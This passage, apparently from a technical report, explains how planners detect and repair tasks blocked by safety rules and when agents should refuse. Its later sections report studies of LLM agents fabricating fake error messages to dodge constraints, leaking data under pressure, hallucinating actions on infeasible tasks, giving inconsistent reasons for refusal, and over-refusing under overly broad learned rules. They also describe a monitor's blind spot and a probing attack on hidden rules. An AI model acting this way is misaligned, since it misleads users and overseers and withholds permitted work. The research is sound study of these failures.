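The map can grow just as quickly. In the thesis's example, a system with 20 yes-or-no variables and two digits has over 100 million states. Programs often handle such systems with binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that each represent a set of states. Each step of the search then applies to entire sets. A diagram can be tiny even for a huge set, but its size depends heavily on the order of the variables, and the order that gives the smallest diagram is hard to find.

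### When the verdict is wrong

If the model is wrong, the search can report that the task is blocked when a permitted route exists (a *false alarm*), or return a plan that the agent cannot carry out or that breaks a rule (a *missed blockage*).

| Error | Effect on the search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the old building omits W | Search cannot find the only permitted route | False alarm |
| Map of the old building labels W "clean" instead of "wash" | Entering W appears to break Rule A | False alarm |
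| Map of the new building still contains W | Search returns D, I, W, L | Missed blockage |
| Map of the new building has no label on the lobby | Search returns D, I, B, L | Missed blockage |

The courier would notice the third error when it looked for a door that no longer exists. It would not notice the fourth, and would cross the lobby believing it had kept every rule. Some errors do no harm. For example, if K1 lost its label, the verdict for the new building would still be correct, because the same route also passes through K2.

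Missing moves are a particular risk when a program learns the map from experience. Tappler and colleagues build their model from traces an agent collects while exploring, and rebuild the model and the shield as more traces arrive. If a courier had never used the door to the wash station, the learned map would not include that door, and the search would raise a false alarm.

Engineers also simplify models on purpose, and they can choose which error to risk. If the simplified model includes every possible move, and perhaps some impossible ones, a "blocked" result is reliable but a plan may fail. If it includes only moves the robot can certainly make, a plan is reliable but a "blocked" result may be wrong.

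Kim and colleagues give an example of the second kind. A robot with momentum cannot follow a planned path exactly, so the planner enlarges the regions to avoid and shrinks the regions to visit. Here, the enlarged region blocks the last leg of a tour that the robot could complete on the original map.

For a robot arm, the map is an approximation, because the arm's position is a list of joint angles that can each vary continuously. Most planners for arms try random positions and connect those that avoid collisions. They are fast, and given enough time they will find a route if there is one. If there is none, they can run forever, so "a timeout is not a guarantee of infeasibility", as Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2025) write in *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility*.

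Their own method divides each joint's range into steps, which turns the possible positions into a grid. It first assumes that every cell is free, then samples positions and marks the cells where it finds collisions. If the marked cells separate the start from the goal, there is no route on the grid. For a four-joint arm reaching into a frame, the method took about 25 seconds with 36 steps per joint and 107 seconds with 72.

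The grid's step size can change the answer. In one example, a two-joint arm had no possible route to its goal, and a grid with 10-degree steps showed this correctly. At 20 degrees, the goal appeared to lie inside an obstacle. At 30 degrees, the barrier disappeared and the grid wrongly showed a route. Thomas and colleagues derive a step size that should prevent such errors, but it is slow to compute, so they also give a quick estimate. The estimate can be slightly too coarse. In one test it was 7.54 degrees, while a direct calculation gave 6.97.

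In *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026) trace the surfaces that obstacles form in the space of joint angles and check whether they separate the start from the goal. Their program also identifies the obstacles responsible. It took at most 7 seconds for four joints and between 82 and 261 seconds for five, but ran out of memory at six. Too coarse a resolution closed a narrow gap, so the program wrongly reported that no route existed.

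Thomas and colleagues went further and demonstrated their method on arms with six and seven joints. Both groups checked that their test problems had no solution by running a sampling planner for about half an hour without success. This check is reasonable for scenes designed to be impossible, but a planner's failure to find a path is the kind of evidence these proofs are meant to replace.

*Hybrid* systems, such as a courier whose battery drains as it moves, combine discrete steps with continuous quantities. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that planning in such systems is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists. Existing tools approximate the quantities and search only up to a fixed bound, so a longer plan may exist even if they find none.

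### A monitor that leaves out the map

A system can enforce safety rules with automata and still be unable to detect that a task is blocked. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor for household robots controlled by a language model. The system translates rules from English into temporal logic, an expert checks the formulas, and the system combines them into one automaton. Before each action, the monitor checks whether the automaton could still reach an accepting state afterward. If not, it blocks the action, sends the language model an explanation of the violation and prompts it for another action.

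The monitor looks for this path in the rule automaton, not in its product with the world. In the courier's new building, it would allow the same endless shuttling that a shield would. Some rules in the experiments also created duties, such as visiting the television at some point after putting a book on the shelf. If the television stood behind a locked door, the automaton would still have a path to acceptance through the label "television", so the monitor would let the robot shelve the book and take on a duty it could not fulfil.

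The main experiments could not reveal this weakness because Yang and colleagues made sure that every task was achievable under its rules. They gave the robots 20 simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. With expert-checked formulas, the system completed 98% of the tasks and never broke a rule. When the language model received the rules only as text, it broke at least one in 38% to 46% of runs. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

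The researchers also ran three tests on a physical robot with rules that contradicted the task. Two comparison systems tried to complete the task anyway and broke the rules, while the monitored robot stopped safely. The tests did not cover a case like the courier's, where the building's layout causes the conflict.

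## Which rules block the task, and the smallest change that would open it

A failed search shows that the rules jointly block the task, but not which rules are responsible. The hospital can repeat the search leaving out each rule in turn if there are only two, but twenty rules have over a million combinations to try, so it would need a better method.

### Cores and corrections

The courier's only blocking core is {A, B}, since neither rule blocks the task alone. A *minimal correction* is a set of rules whose removal makes the task possible, when removing only some of them would not. The courier has two minimal corrections, {A} and {B}. Removing A opens the clean corridor, and removing B opens the lobby.

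Every correction must contain at least one rule from every core, because the rules in any core it missed would still block the task. Conversely, once the hospital has removed at least one rule from every core, no complete core remains, so the task is possible. Computer scientists call a set that overlaps every set in a collection a *hitting set*. A correction is minimal if it is a hitting set of the cores and dropping any rule from it would leave some core without a removed rule.

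Suppose, for this section only, that the hospital adds Rule C, which forbids the courier from entering a clean area even after washing.

| Route | Rules it breaks |
|---|---|
| D, I, B, L | B |
| D, I, K1, K2, L | A and C |

There are now two cores, {A, B} and {B, C}, because Rule B closes the lobby and Rules A and C each close the corridor. The minimal corrections are {B} and {A, C}. Removing Rule A alone is no longer enough, since Rule C would keep the corridor closed.

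The correction {A, C} is *minimal* because both of its rules are necessary, but not *minimum* because {B} has fewer. Raman and Kress-Gazit draw the same distinction for cores. They look for minimal cores because existing software finds them efficiently, and they knew of no practical algorithm for finding minimum ones.

### Finding a core

The simpler of their two methods tests the rules one at a time. The program leaves out a rule and checks whether the others still block the task. If they do, it discards the rule for good. Otherwise, it puts the rule back. For the courier with three rules, this takes three checks:

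1. Without Rule A, Rules B and C still block the task, so the program discards Rule A.
2. Without Rule B, only Rule C is left and the lobby is open, so the program keeps Rule B.
3. Without Rule C, only Rule B is left and the corridor is open, so the program keeps Rule C.

The result is the core {B, C}, which contains no unnecessary rule because removing rules can only open routes. If the task became possible when Rule B was removed and Rule C was still in force, it would remain possible if more rules were removed.

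Which core the program finds depends on the order in which it tests the rules. If it had started with Rule C, it would have found {A, B}. A hospital that saw only {B, C} might suspend Rule C and expect a delivery, but {A, B} would still block the task. The hospital should therefore repeat the search after every change or compute the other cores.

Each check can be slow when the environment can interfere, because the program has to work out whether the robot has a strategy that is guaranteed to succeed. Raman and Kress-Gazit's other method needs fewer of these checks. It uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. The formula has separate variables for each time step, such as "the courier is in K1 at step 2". The formula combines the starting position, the map, the rules at every step, and the requirement that the robot be at its goal at the last step.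 If the formula can't be made true, the solver returns a minimal set of conflicting parts, and the program translates these back into sentences of the specification.

The difficulty is choosing the number of steps. The table shows what the solver would report for the courier under its usual two rules if the courier is also allowed to spend a step waiting.

| Steps | Routes short enough, ignoring the rules | Reported cause |
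|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | The map alone |
| 3 | D, I, B, L | The map and Rule B |
| 4 or more | D, I, B, L and D, I, K1, K2, L | The map, Rule A and Rule B |

With three steps, the report would list only Rule B as a cause, and the hospital might never consider suspending Rule A. Raman and Kress-Gazit describe a similar error. One of their robots must reach a room at the far end of its workspace, but may not enter a room on the way while it senses a person. The solver lists only the map as a cause when it uses eight steps or fewer, and adds the rule when it uses nine. The number of steps never has to exceed the number of distinct states, but Raman and Kress-Gazit know of no efficient way to find the smallest number that is enough. They used 15 steps for most of their examples.

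If the environment can interfere, the program first computes a strategy that lets the environment defeat the robot. Sometimes one fixed sequence of events defeats the robot whatever it does, and the program can add that sequence to the formula. If the robot would get stuck immediately, a formula covering a single step is enough. In the remaining cases, the program tests the rules one at a time.

Most calls to the solver took less than a millisecond, but one small change to a specification raised the time to about a minute. A check in the one-at-a-time method took about 5 milliseconds in one example. The examples were small, and Raman and Kress-Gazit left a systematic comparison of the methods to future work.

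A core, a minimal set of conflicting requirements, can shorten the explanation of why a task is unachievable. In one example, a robot carries hazardous items to the porch of a house. It must stay and radio for help when it senses a person, and it may not be in the porch without an item. If a person appears as it delivers an item, it must stay because of the person and leave because it no longer has the item. An earlier tool highlighted every starting condition and safety rule in the specification. The method that finds a core highlighted only a few sentences, and removing any one of them would have made the specification achievable.

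In another example, a robot has to get from the deck to the porch. It must keep out of the kitchen when it senses a person and out of the living room when it senses a fire. The robot may never reach the porch if the person and the fire keep appearing in turn. The core contained the rules that blocked the robot and left out an irrelevant rule about its equipment.

### Relaxing part of a rule

A core explains why the task is blocked, but removing a whole rule may be a larger change than the task requires. Kim and colleagues call the search for smaller changes the *Minimal Revision Problem*. Their "revision" is what we call relaxing, because the user still wants everything in the specification and gives up only what the robot cannot achieve, which is a separate matter from whether a rule was wrong in the first place.

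They begin with one automaton for the whole specification, including the task and the rules. Each transition has a condition made up of *literals*, which are labels or their negations. For example, after the ward and before the laboratory, the courier's automaton stays in the same state as long as the next label satisfies

¬lab ∧ ¬wash ∧ ¬clean ∧ ¬lobby.

A *relaxation* deletes literals from such conditions. It keeps the automaton's states, starting state and accepting states, and may not add transitions or literals. The relaxed automaton therefore accepts every trace that the original did, and usually more. The *distance* between them is the number of deleted literals, counting a literal once for each transition it is deleted from. The problem is to find a relaxation that the robot can satisfy in its world, at the smallest possible distance from the original.

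Deleting ¬clean from the condition above lets the contaminated courier walk through the corridor, and deleting ¬lobby lets the courier cross the lobby. Both relaxations have distance 1.

A third relaxation also has distance 1. It removes the literal "lab" from the transition that completes the task, so the automaton would count the task as complete when the courier returned from the ward to the dock. Under this measure, abandoning the delivery is no worse than breaking a rule.

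In Kim and colleagues' stacking example, a robot has to bring two objects to location 3 but can move only one at a time. The product automaton has 36 states and 240 transitions, and no accepting state is reachable, so the task is unachievable as specified. Their program took 0.038 seconds to propose deleting the literal "object 1 is in location 3" from one transition. The robot then leaves object 1 where it is and moves only object 2. Kim and colleagues note that a user might have written the original requirement to get object 2 on top of object 1. In that case, the smallest change would give up the stack the user wanted.

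### Why the smallest change is hard to find

To search for relaxations, the program adds *disabled edges* to the product. These are moves that the map allows but the automaton's conditions currently forbid. Each one carries the literals that would have to be deleted to enable it. A path to an accepting state then corresponds to a relaxation, and its cost is the number of different literals it carries:

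cost = |Λ(e₁) ∪ Λ(e₂) ∪ … ∪ Λ(eₙ)|,

where Λ(e) is the set of literals on edge e.

Because we take the union, each deletion counts only once, however often the path uses it. The courier must delete ¬clean to enter K1 and again to enter K2, but both moves use the same transition of the automaton, so the corridor route requires one deletion rather than two.

Ordinary shortest-path algorithms, such as Dijkstra's, require weights that add up along a path, so that the path with the lowest total to an intermediate point is also the best one to continue from. This can fail with unions, because a path with a higher total at that point may already include deletions that the remaining steps need. If the program counted every violation separately, the weights would add up and this problem would disappear.

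Kim and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. Computers can check a proposed solution to such a problem quickly, but nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case efficiently. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause contains three conditions on the variables, at least one of which must hold.

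The reduction turns 3-SAT into a path problem. The path first meets a fork for each variable, with one branch for "true" and one for "false". Each branch has a gap, and closing it uses one unit of the budget. This also closes a gap in every clause that the chosen value satisfies. After the forks, the path has to cross every clause. With n variables, a budget of n units is just enough to close one branch's gap at each fork. The path can therefore reach the end within the budget exactly when some choice of values satisfies all the clauses. An efficient algorithm for the smallest relaxation would also solve 3-SAT efficiently.

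The problem gets harder as the number of possible deletions grows. A hospital that has ten rules and only wants to suspend whole rules can try all 1,024 combinations, starting with the smallest. An automaton for a complicated task may have hundreds of literals, which is too many to try every combination.

### A fast method that can miss the smallest change

Kim and colleagues therefore propose a heuristic, a fast method that does not always find the best answer. It adapts Dijkstra's algorithm and stores a single set of deletions for each node of the graph.

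1. Give the starting node the empty set. Treat every other node as not yet reached.
2. Choose the unvisited node with the smallest set.
3. For each neighbour, combine the chosen node's set with the literals on the edge between them. If the result is smaller than the neighbour's current set, or the neighbour has none, store it there.
4. Return to step 2 until no reachable nodes are left.

Because the tasks never end, the program also needs a loop that returns to the accepting state. It runs the same procedure again from each accepting state it has reached, without recounting deletions already made on the path to that state.

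They give an example in which the heuristic fails. The graph has nodes v1 to v6. The robot starts at v1, and its goal is v6. The possible deletions are numbered 1 to 4.

| Node | Deletions the heuristic stores | Number |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | none | 0 |
| v2 | 1 | 1 |
| v3 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| v4 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| v5 | 1, 2, 4 | 3 |
| v6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |

The path can reach v4 through v2 or v3. The heuristic keeps the set {1, 2} from the path through v2 because the set from the path through v3 is no smaller. The steps after v4 need deletions 3 and 4, so the heuristic returns four deletions, {1, 2, 3, 4}. The path through v3 needs only three, {1, 3, 4}, because it already includes deletion 3 when it reaches v4.

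The heuristic always finds a relaxation if one exists, but there is no general limit on how much larger it can be than the smallest one. For any number m greater than 2, Kim and colleagues construct a graph where the heuristic returns m + 1 deletions and the smallest relaxation has three. They also prove that the heuristic's result is at most twice the smallest size for one restricted class of graphs without loops.

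To see how often this matters, they compared the heuristic with a brute-force search on random graphs. They ran 200 tests for each size and gave the brute-force search up to eight hours per test.

| Nodes | Tests brute force finished | Average time, brute force | Average time, heuristic | Heuristic's worst result relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 200 | 0.10 s | 0.06 s | 1.33 |
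| 100 | 198 | 510 s | 0.08 s | 1.13 |
| 196 | 171 | 1,025 s | 0.19 s | 1.00 |
| 324 | 158 | 993 s | 0.67 s | 1.20 |
| 400 | 143 | 1,110 s | 0.67 s | 1.00 |
| 529 | 137 | 2,154 s | 1.88 s | 1.00 |

The heuristic finished every test and usually found the optimum, but the last column covers only tests that the brute-force search also finished, which were probably the easier ones. With 529 nodes, the largest optimum the brute-force search found had five deletions, while the heuristic returned up to 30 in the full set of tests. Nobody knows how close those larger answers were to the optimum.

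On larger random graphs, the heuristic averaged 76 seconds with 10,000 nodes. With about 60,000 nodes, it took nearly two hours and finished only two of ten tests. Kim and colleagues regard this as roughly the limit of their program, which they wrote in Python without much optimization.

They also tried it on more realistic tasks. In one, a robot had to collect data at three sites in a fixed order, upload it after each visit and avoid certain stretches of road. The product had 36,824 states, and after about 16 minutes the program suggested dropping one of the collection sites from part of the specification. In another, two robots recharged while uploading. The product had 65,966 states, and after about 24 minutes the program suggested dropping an upload point for one of the robots.

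In all four robot examples, including the stacking task, the program deleted a destination for a robot or an object and never relaxed a prohibition. Users need a way to tell the program which of the two they would rather give up.

### When some requirements matter more

Kim and Fainekos (2014), in *Revision of Specification Automata under Quantitative Preferences*, let the user give each literal a number that expresses how much they want to keep it. They define a *min-sum* version of the problem, which minimizes the total value of the deleted literals, and a *min-max* version, which minimizes the highest value among them.

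The min-sum version is NP-complete, since it becomes the original problem when all the values are 1. The min-max version can be solved exactly and efficiently. Counting the same deletion twice doesn't change the maximum, so it no longer matters whether two parts of a path share deletions, and Dijkstra's algorithm works with its basic logic unchanged.

The min-sum and min-max versions can give quite different answers. In the data-collection task, Kim and Fainekos gave the three sites values of 3, 4 and 5, the upload points 20, and the road intersections 1, and used the same values for requirements to avoid these places. The min-sum program deleted two literals with a total value of 4, one for avoiding the first site and one for avoiding an intersection. The min-max program deleted four literals, whose highest value was 3 and whose total was 8.

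With the value of avoiding each intersection raised from 1 to 10, the min-sum program kept those prohibitions and dropped a requirement to visit the third site, for a penalty of 5. The values a user assigns can therefore determine whether the robot gives up part of its task or part of a restriction.

On random graphs with 196 nodes, the min-max program deleted 1.8 times as many literals as the min-sum program on average, and up to eight times as many. The min-sum program sometimes deleted a literal more than twice as valuable as any the min-max program deleted. The min-sum program used the same kind of heuristic as before, and the total value of the literals it deleted was at most 1.62 times the optimum in tests where a brute-force search could find the optimum.

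### Removing obstacles

Kim and colleagues compare their work with the *minimum constraint removal* problem, which Kris Hauser formulated for robot motion planning in 2012. The problem is to find the smallest set of geometric constraints, such as obstacles, whose removal would give the robot a path to its goal. A removed obstacle stays removed for the whole path, so the total is again a union, in which each obstacle counts once however often the path crosses it.

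The main difference is that in Hauser's problem the program removes whole obstacles in space, while in Kim and colleagues' it deletes individual literals from an automaton's transitions. A rule about a forbidden place fits either approach. Rule B, for instance, is equivalent to an obstacle that fills the lobby.

Rule A depends on the courier's history, so no fixed region of the floor plan represents it. In the product, though, we could draw it as an obstacle that covers every move into a clean area in state a1. Removing the fewest such obstacles would give a correction that drops the fewest whole rules.

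### Repairing specifications automatically

*Specification repair* means changing an unachievable specification to make it achievable. Georgescu and colleagues do this while the agent is working. Their system monitors the environment and pauses the agent when something happens that its assumptions had excluded. It then weakens those assumptions to fit the new observation and checks whether the specification is still achievable. The system weakens the requirements on the agent only if it isn't. It uses inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples, so people can read what it has changed.

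The mine pump example shows why the second step may be necessary. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they can, that assumption must be dropped, and the two pump rules form a blocking core. Relaxing either rule would resolve the conflict, but one choice risks a flood and the other an explosion, so someone still has to decide which risk is more acceptable.

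In tests on the mine pump and the video game Seaquest, agents with these adaptive shields earned near-optimal rewards and complied fully with their specifications. But once a repair has weakened a requirement, full compliance means only that the agent meets the weaker version.

An agent may not need to decide in advance which requirement to give up. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) studies cases where no strategy can guarantee all of an agent's objectives. One of its methods maximizes what the agent can guarantee whatever the environment does. Others take advantage of how the environment actually behaves. For example, if the door to the wash station might be locked, a courier could try it first and have a rule relaxed only if it is locked. The prototype scaled well, and its extra features added little running time.

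Recent systems also use language models. Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, describe a drone that follows instructions in ordinary language. A model translates each instruction into a formula with positions and deadlines, and a mathematical solver looks for a flight path. If there is none, the repair has four steps:

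1. The solver extracts a minimal set of conflicting constraints, which is a core.
2. The program traces these constraints back to parts of the formula.
3. For each conflict, a language model chooses whether to relax the timing or the condition itself, such as how close the drone must get to a place.
4. The solver calculates how much to relax it, using penalties that keep the changes small, and plans a path that satisfies the repaired formula exactly.

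Ping and colleagues use a language model to make the choice in step 3 because a mathematically small change can be the wrong one. A solver might loosen an essential condition when the user would have accepted a later deadline. The model is given the original instruction, so it can take such intentions into account. It cannot relax obstacles or no-fly zones, because the program never offers it safety constraints to change.

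Ping and colleagues' translation model has only half a billion parameters, but it produced exactly the right formula for 98.0% of the test instructions, compared with 94.8% for a fine-tuned model with 13 billion parameters. These figures measure translation, not the quality of the repairs. They also report that the complete system recovered from infeasible instructions, and they demonstrated it on a real drone in a search-and-rescue task.

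This approach would not get the courier to the laboratory. Both rules are safety rules, so the program could relax only the task. More time would not help, because the courier has no permitted route of any length. The hospital would have to accept a different destination or classify one of the rules as negotiable.

Another kind of repair gives the robot new skills instead of changing the requirements. In *INPROVF*, Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider a factory robot that carries a full cup towards an area where empty cups are forbidden. On the way, the cup unexpectedly becomes empty. The robot can't continue with its existing skills without breaking a rule, so a language model proposes a new skill, such as carrying the cup back. A formal checker then tests whether the specification is achievable with that skill. If it isn't, the system sends the model the safety rule the skill would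 break or the goal the robot still can't achieve, and the model tries again.

Meng and colleagues tested 12 such disruptions in four settings, running each three times with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024. The system found a working repair in 35 of the 36 runs (97.22%). Without the checker's feedback, the success rate fell to 72.22%. It fell to 55.56% when the model received the robot's situation only in formal notation, without a description in ordinary language. In the smallest setting, the system took about 92 seconds on average, compared with 144 for an older method that used no language model. In the three larger settings, the older method did not finish within its 50-minute limit.

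The checker's guarantee depends on the robot being able to perform the new skill. For the courier, a suitable skill would be disinfecting itself in the ward instead of relying on a nurse, if the hospital counted this as washing.

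## Refusing the task

The courier has no permitted way to make its delivery until somebody changes the rules, the building or the courier's skills. The simplest response is to refuse, but refusing can do harm if the agent stops in a bad place, or mislead people if the agent gives the wrong reason.

### What a sound refusal contains

A refusal is *sound* if it meets four conditions:

1. The agent stops before it takes any irreversible step.
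2. It says truthfully that a rule blocks the task.
3. It names the blocking rules, unless it has to keep them confidential.
4. It says what it could still do.

At the dock of the new building, the courier might report: "I cannot get from the ward to the laboratory without breaking a rule. Rule A closes the clean corridor and Rule B closes the lobby. I can still visit the ward and come back."

The courier can truthfully blame the rules because the search fails with them and succeeds without them. The blocking core supplies their names.

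An agent that refuses a task should also give its actual reason for stopping. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a borderline case on its Alignment Science Blog. Researchers asked a version of Claude without internet access to search GitHub, a site for sharing code, for projects on various topics. For some topics it produced a list, perhaps from memory, and for others it said it was unable to search. It was in fact unable to search, but that doesn't explain why it helped with one topic and not another.

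Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, warn that an attacker could work out an agent's hidden rules by probing its refusals, an attack they call *constraint distillation*. One wording they suggest for refusals is "Due to internal constraints, I am unable to proceed with this request." This is truthful but doesn't tell the user which rule to ask about. A bank's agent could say this to customers and send the names of the rules to the bank's own staff.

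### Refusing at the start and stopping halfway

A step is irreversible if the agent can never get back to the same place with its rule automata in the same states. In the new building, the courier's first move, into the ward, is irreversible because it cannot wash afterwards. A courier that searches the product before it sets off can refuse while it is still clean, whereas one that discovers the conflict in the ward can return to the dock but will still be contaminated.

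Stopping partway through a task can be worse than never starting it. For example, if a software agent stops a transfer between two accounts after the withdrawal but before the deposit, the money is in neither account.

An agent can't always find out in time to refuse at the start, though. In the version of the building where the door to the wash station is permanently locked with probability 0.2, the courier has to enter the ward to try the door. Refusing at the dock would give up an 80% chance of a delivery that breaks no rule, but if the courier tries, it must be prepared to stop halfway in the other 20% of cases. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what stopping halfway would involve.

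### Why refusal makes a good default

The courier can refuse based only on the result of the search. It does not need to know whether contaminating the clean corridor is worse than entering the lobby, or how much a delivery is worth. An agent that picks a route has to answer at least the first question, and a courier that may have learned Rule A wrongly has little basis for judging how serious a violation would be.

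The hospital can also correct a refusal more easily than a violation. If it disagrees with the refusal, it can send the courier through the lobby a few minutes later, but it cannot undo a trip through the clean corridor.

A fixed default is also harder to manipulate. If the courier broke rules whenever a delivery seemed important enough, staff in a hurry would soon learn to call every delivery urgent.

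None of this helps if the courier misjudges whether it can make the delivery safely. A false alarm means the hospital misses a delivery it could have received, and if the courier fails to notice that the safety constraint rules out the delivery, it does not refuse at all.

### When stopping is dangerous

Refusal looks much less safe when the agent is already moving. The autonomous car behind a badly parked vehicle may not cross the solid double white line to pass it. If the car refuses to pass and stops, it is standing in a traffic lane, where another car may run into it. The mine pump is an even harder case, because when high water and methane occur together, the controller breaks a rule even if it does nothing.

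An agent that refuses a task can keep acting until it reaches a safe place to stop. For example, an automated car that gives up on passing can still drive to a side street. Engineers of automated vehicles call such a stable, stopped state a *minimal risk condition*. They can decide in advance which states are safe to stop in, then make sure that the agent can always reach one.

To find the states from which the agent can still stop safely, the computer searches backward from the safe stopping states rather than from the completed task. If the environment can interfere, it computes the attractor of the safe stopping states instead. A shield can then remove any action that would take the agent outside the resulting set.

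If the door may be locked, whether the courier should refuse the task depends on what the hospital accepts at the dock. Rules A and B allow a contaminated courier to stand there. If the hospital counts this as a safe stop, the courier can try the door and return to the dock if it is locked. If the hospital accepts only a clean courier, a locked door would leave the courier with no safe place to stop, so it should refuse before entering the ward.

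This reply weakens the claim that refusal needs no judgement, since somebody has to decide which states are safe enough. But engineers can decide this once, without time pressure, for every task the agent will get. The reply also fails if the agent can't reach any safe stopping state without breaking a rule. The agent must then break a rule whatever it does, so it should choose the violation that does the least damage.

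### When the rule is too broad

A learned rule may forbid more than the people who taught it intended. Suppose the courier had learned that, until it has washed, it may enter no room except the ward and the dock. In a building without a wash station, it would correctly conclude that its rule forbids every errand from the ward to any room but the dock, and it would refuse them all, which would make it useless as a courier. It would still refuse them if the hospital lifted Rule B, because the learned rule also keeps it out of the lobby.

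Defenders of refusal can answer that it at least exposes the mistake. A courier that names the broad rule each time it refuses gives the hospital good reason to examine that rule, while quietly breaking the rule would leave the mistake in place. This works only if somebody reads the messages and has the authority to act on them. Refusal is therefore most useful as a first response, after which a person can decide what to do or revise the rule.

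Caution also doesn't have to reduce an agent's usefulness as much as it often does. *LCO* (Wan, Chen et al., 2026) studies language-model agents that cause harmful side effects while pursuing a goal. In its method, the model writes three to five safety constraints for the task before acting, then generates several candidate actions and improves them by combining and altering them. If every candidate breaks the constraints, the system halts.

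Wan and colleagues tested their method on simulated tasks with risks such as privacy leaks and financial losses. Without a safeguard, GPT-4 behaved unsafely in 22.22% of cases. An existing defence, adapted from protection against malicious prompts, reduced this to 6.99%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 7.57 to 4.17. Their method also reached 6.99%, with a helpfulness score of 7.28. The models are old, and the tasks were not designed to be blocked, but the comparison suggests that much of the lost helpfulness came from failing to look for a safe alternative. The system may still halt when a safe alternative exists, because it examines only a sample of the possible actions.

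### Do language-model agents notice?

A planner that searches the product will always detect an infeasible task if its model is correct. Many language-model agents do not run such a search, so they have to recognise from the instructions and their surroundings when a task is infeasible.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents recognize that they can't complete a task. The researchers started with 2,327 tasks from four existing collections, in which an agent works with a fixed set of software tools, such as a function for making payments. Three models attempted the tasks. The researchers then removed the tools that appeared in every successful run, leaving 1,036 tasks that should have been infeasible. Two annotators examined 283 of these and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible.

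Nine models were then told to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to give a stop signal if it was not. The *false continue rate* is the share of infeasible tasks on which a model continued. The table also shows how many tokens (the word fragments models read and write) each model used on infeasible tasks.

| Model | False continue rate | Success on original tasks | Tokens if it stopped early | Tokens if it carried on and failed |
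|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 51.1% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 50.1% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 59.0% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9% | 59.2% | 3,600 | 9,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 59.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 56.5% | 3,800 | 10,300 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 58.0% | 2,400 | 8,700 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.1% | 58.4% | 2,500 | 8,600 |
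| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 57.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

Failing late took 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens as stopping early. The models that were best at completing tasks were not the best at recognising infeasible ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate but carried on with more than half of the infeasible tasks. Long conversations with customers of shops and airlines were the hardest setting, with false continue rates between 25.2% and 99.1%.

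Larger models did better in the Qwen3.5 family and worse in the Llama 3.1 family. Letting a model reason before answering lowered the rate by 14.6 percentage points for two of the Qwen models, but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% for the largest. That model tended to suggest outside services to the user instead of giving the stop signal. A sound refusal may include such suggestions if the agent also says clearly that it cannot do the task.

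The most effective change was to have one model plan and another carry out the plan. Qwen3.5-122B had a false continue rate of 57.8% when it worked alone, but the rate was 2.6% when it planned and GPT-OSS-120B executed. The choice of planner mattered much more than the choice of executor. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the planner has to list the necessary tools before the executor uses any.

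Some of the false continuations may be less serious than they look. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which they had classed the final answer as correct despite the missing tools. In 91, the model had answered without calling any of the required tools, and the researchers suspect that it had memorised the answers from public data. It is unclear how common such answers were, because the researchers report equal numbers of correct completions and false continuations for each model, yet their token figures imply that some of those runs failed.

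The study also tests only part of what a rule-bound agent needs. When an agent lacks a tool, the task is physically impossible rather than blocked by a rule, so the agent cannot succeed by breaking one. The instructions told the models to check feasibility, so agents may do worse without that instruction. On the other hand, developers have released newer models since the study appeared in May 2026.

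*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes a category of tasks whose goals sound reasonable but are unachievable in the agent's environment, such as filling in a field that a web form doesn't have. The researchers ran agents on these tasks, froze each run at a point where the evidence clearly showed the problem, and asked a range of models for the next action. A judge model, o4-mini, labeled answers faithful if they reported the problem, incomplete if they kept searching, and hallucinated if they did something such as clicking a button that didn't exist.

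On unachievable goals, the share of hallucinated actions ranged from 34.8% for DeepSeek-reasoner to 65.0% for Llama-3.3-70B, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 45.7% and GPT-4o at 59.3%. Many of the remaining answers were not clear refusals either. Zhang and colleagues also report an average score for each model, and these scores are consistent with giving an incomplete answer half the credit of a faithful one. If that is how they scored answers, GPT-4o clearly reported the problem in only about 8% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 13%, and DeepSeek-reasoner in about 41%.

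These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The judge agreed with human labels on only about 76% of a validation sample. The frozen format counts an agent as incomplete even if it would have reported the problem after looking at one more page.

### Agents that invent an excuse

An agent may recognise that it can't proceed and still not give the true reason. Rodríguez and colleagues began their study after a user threatened a GPT-4o banking agent with termination and the agent produced three fake software error messages. When the user moved on, the agent resumed working normally. They call this *constraint-evasive fabrication*, in which an agent that cannot satisfy all its rules invents an outside obstacle and presents it as fact.

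To study this, they built a bank agent on GPT-4o that had to help customers with billing but had no permitted way to access the billing records. A second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers raised the pressure over nine levels. The first four left the agent every honest option. Later levels removed these options in turn, preventing the agent from sharing data in its prompt, dropping its role as a bank employee, citing policy, or retracting what it had said.

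Over 360 turns at the four mildest levels, the agent fabricated nothing, though it leaked data 62 times and dropped its role 26 times. Those responses were honest, but they were not sound refusals.

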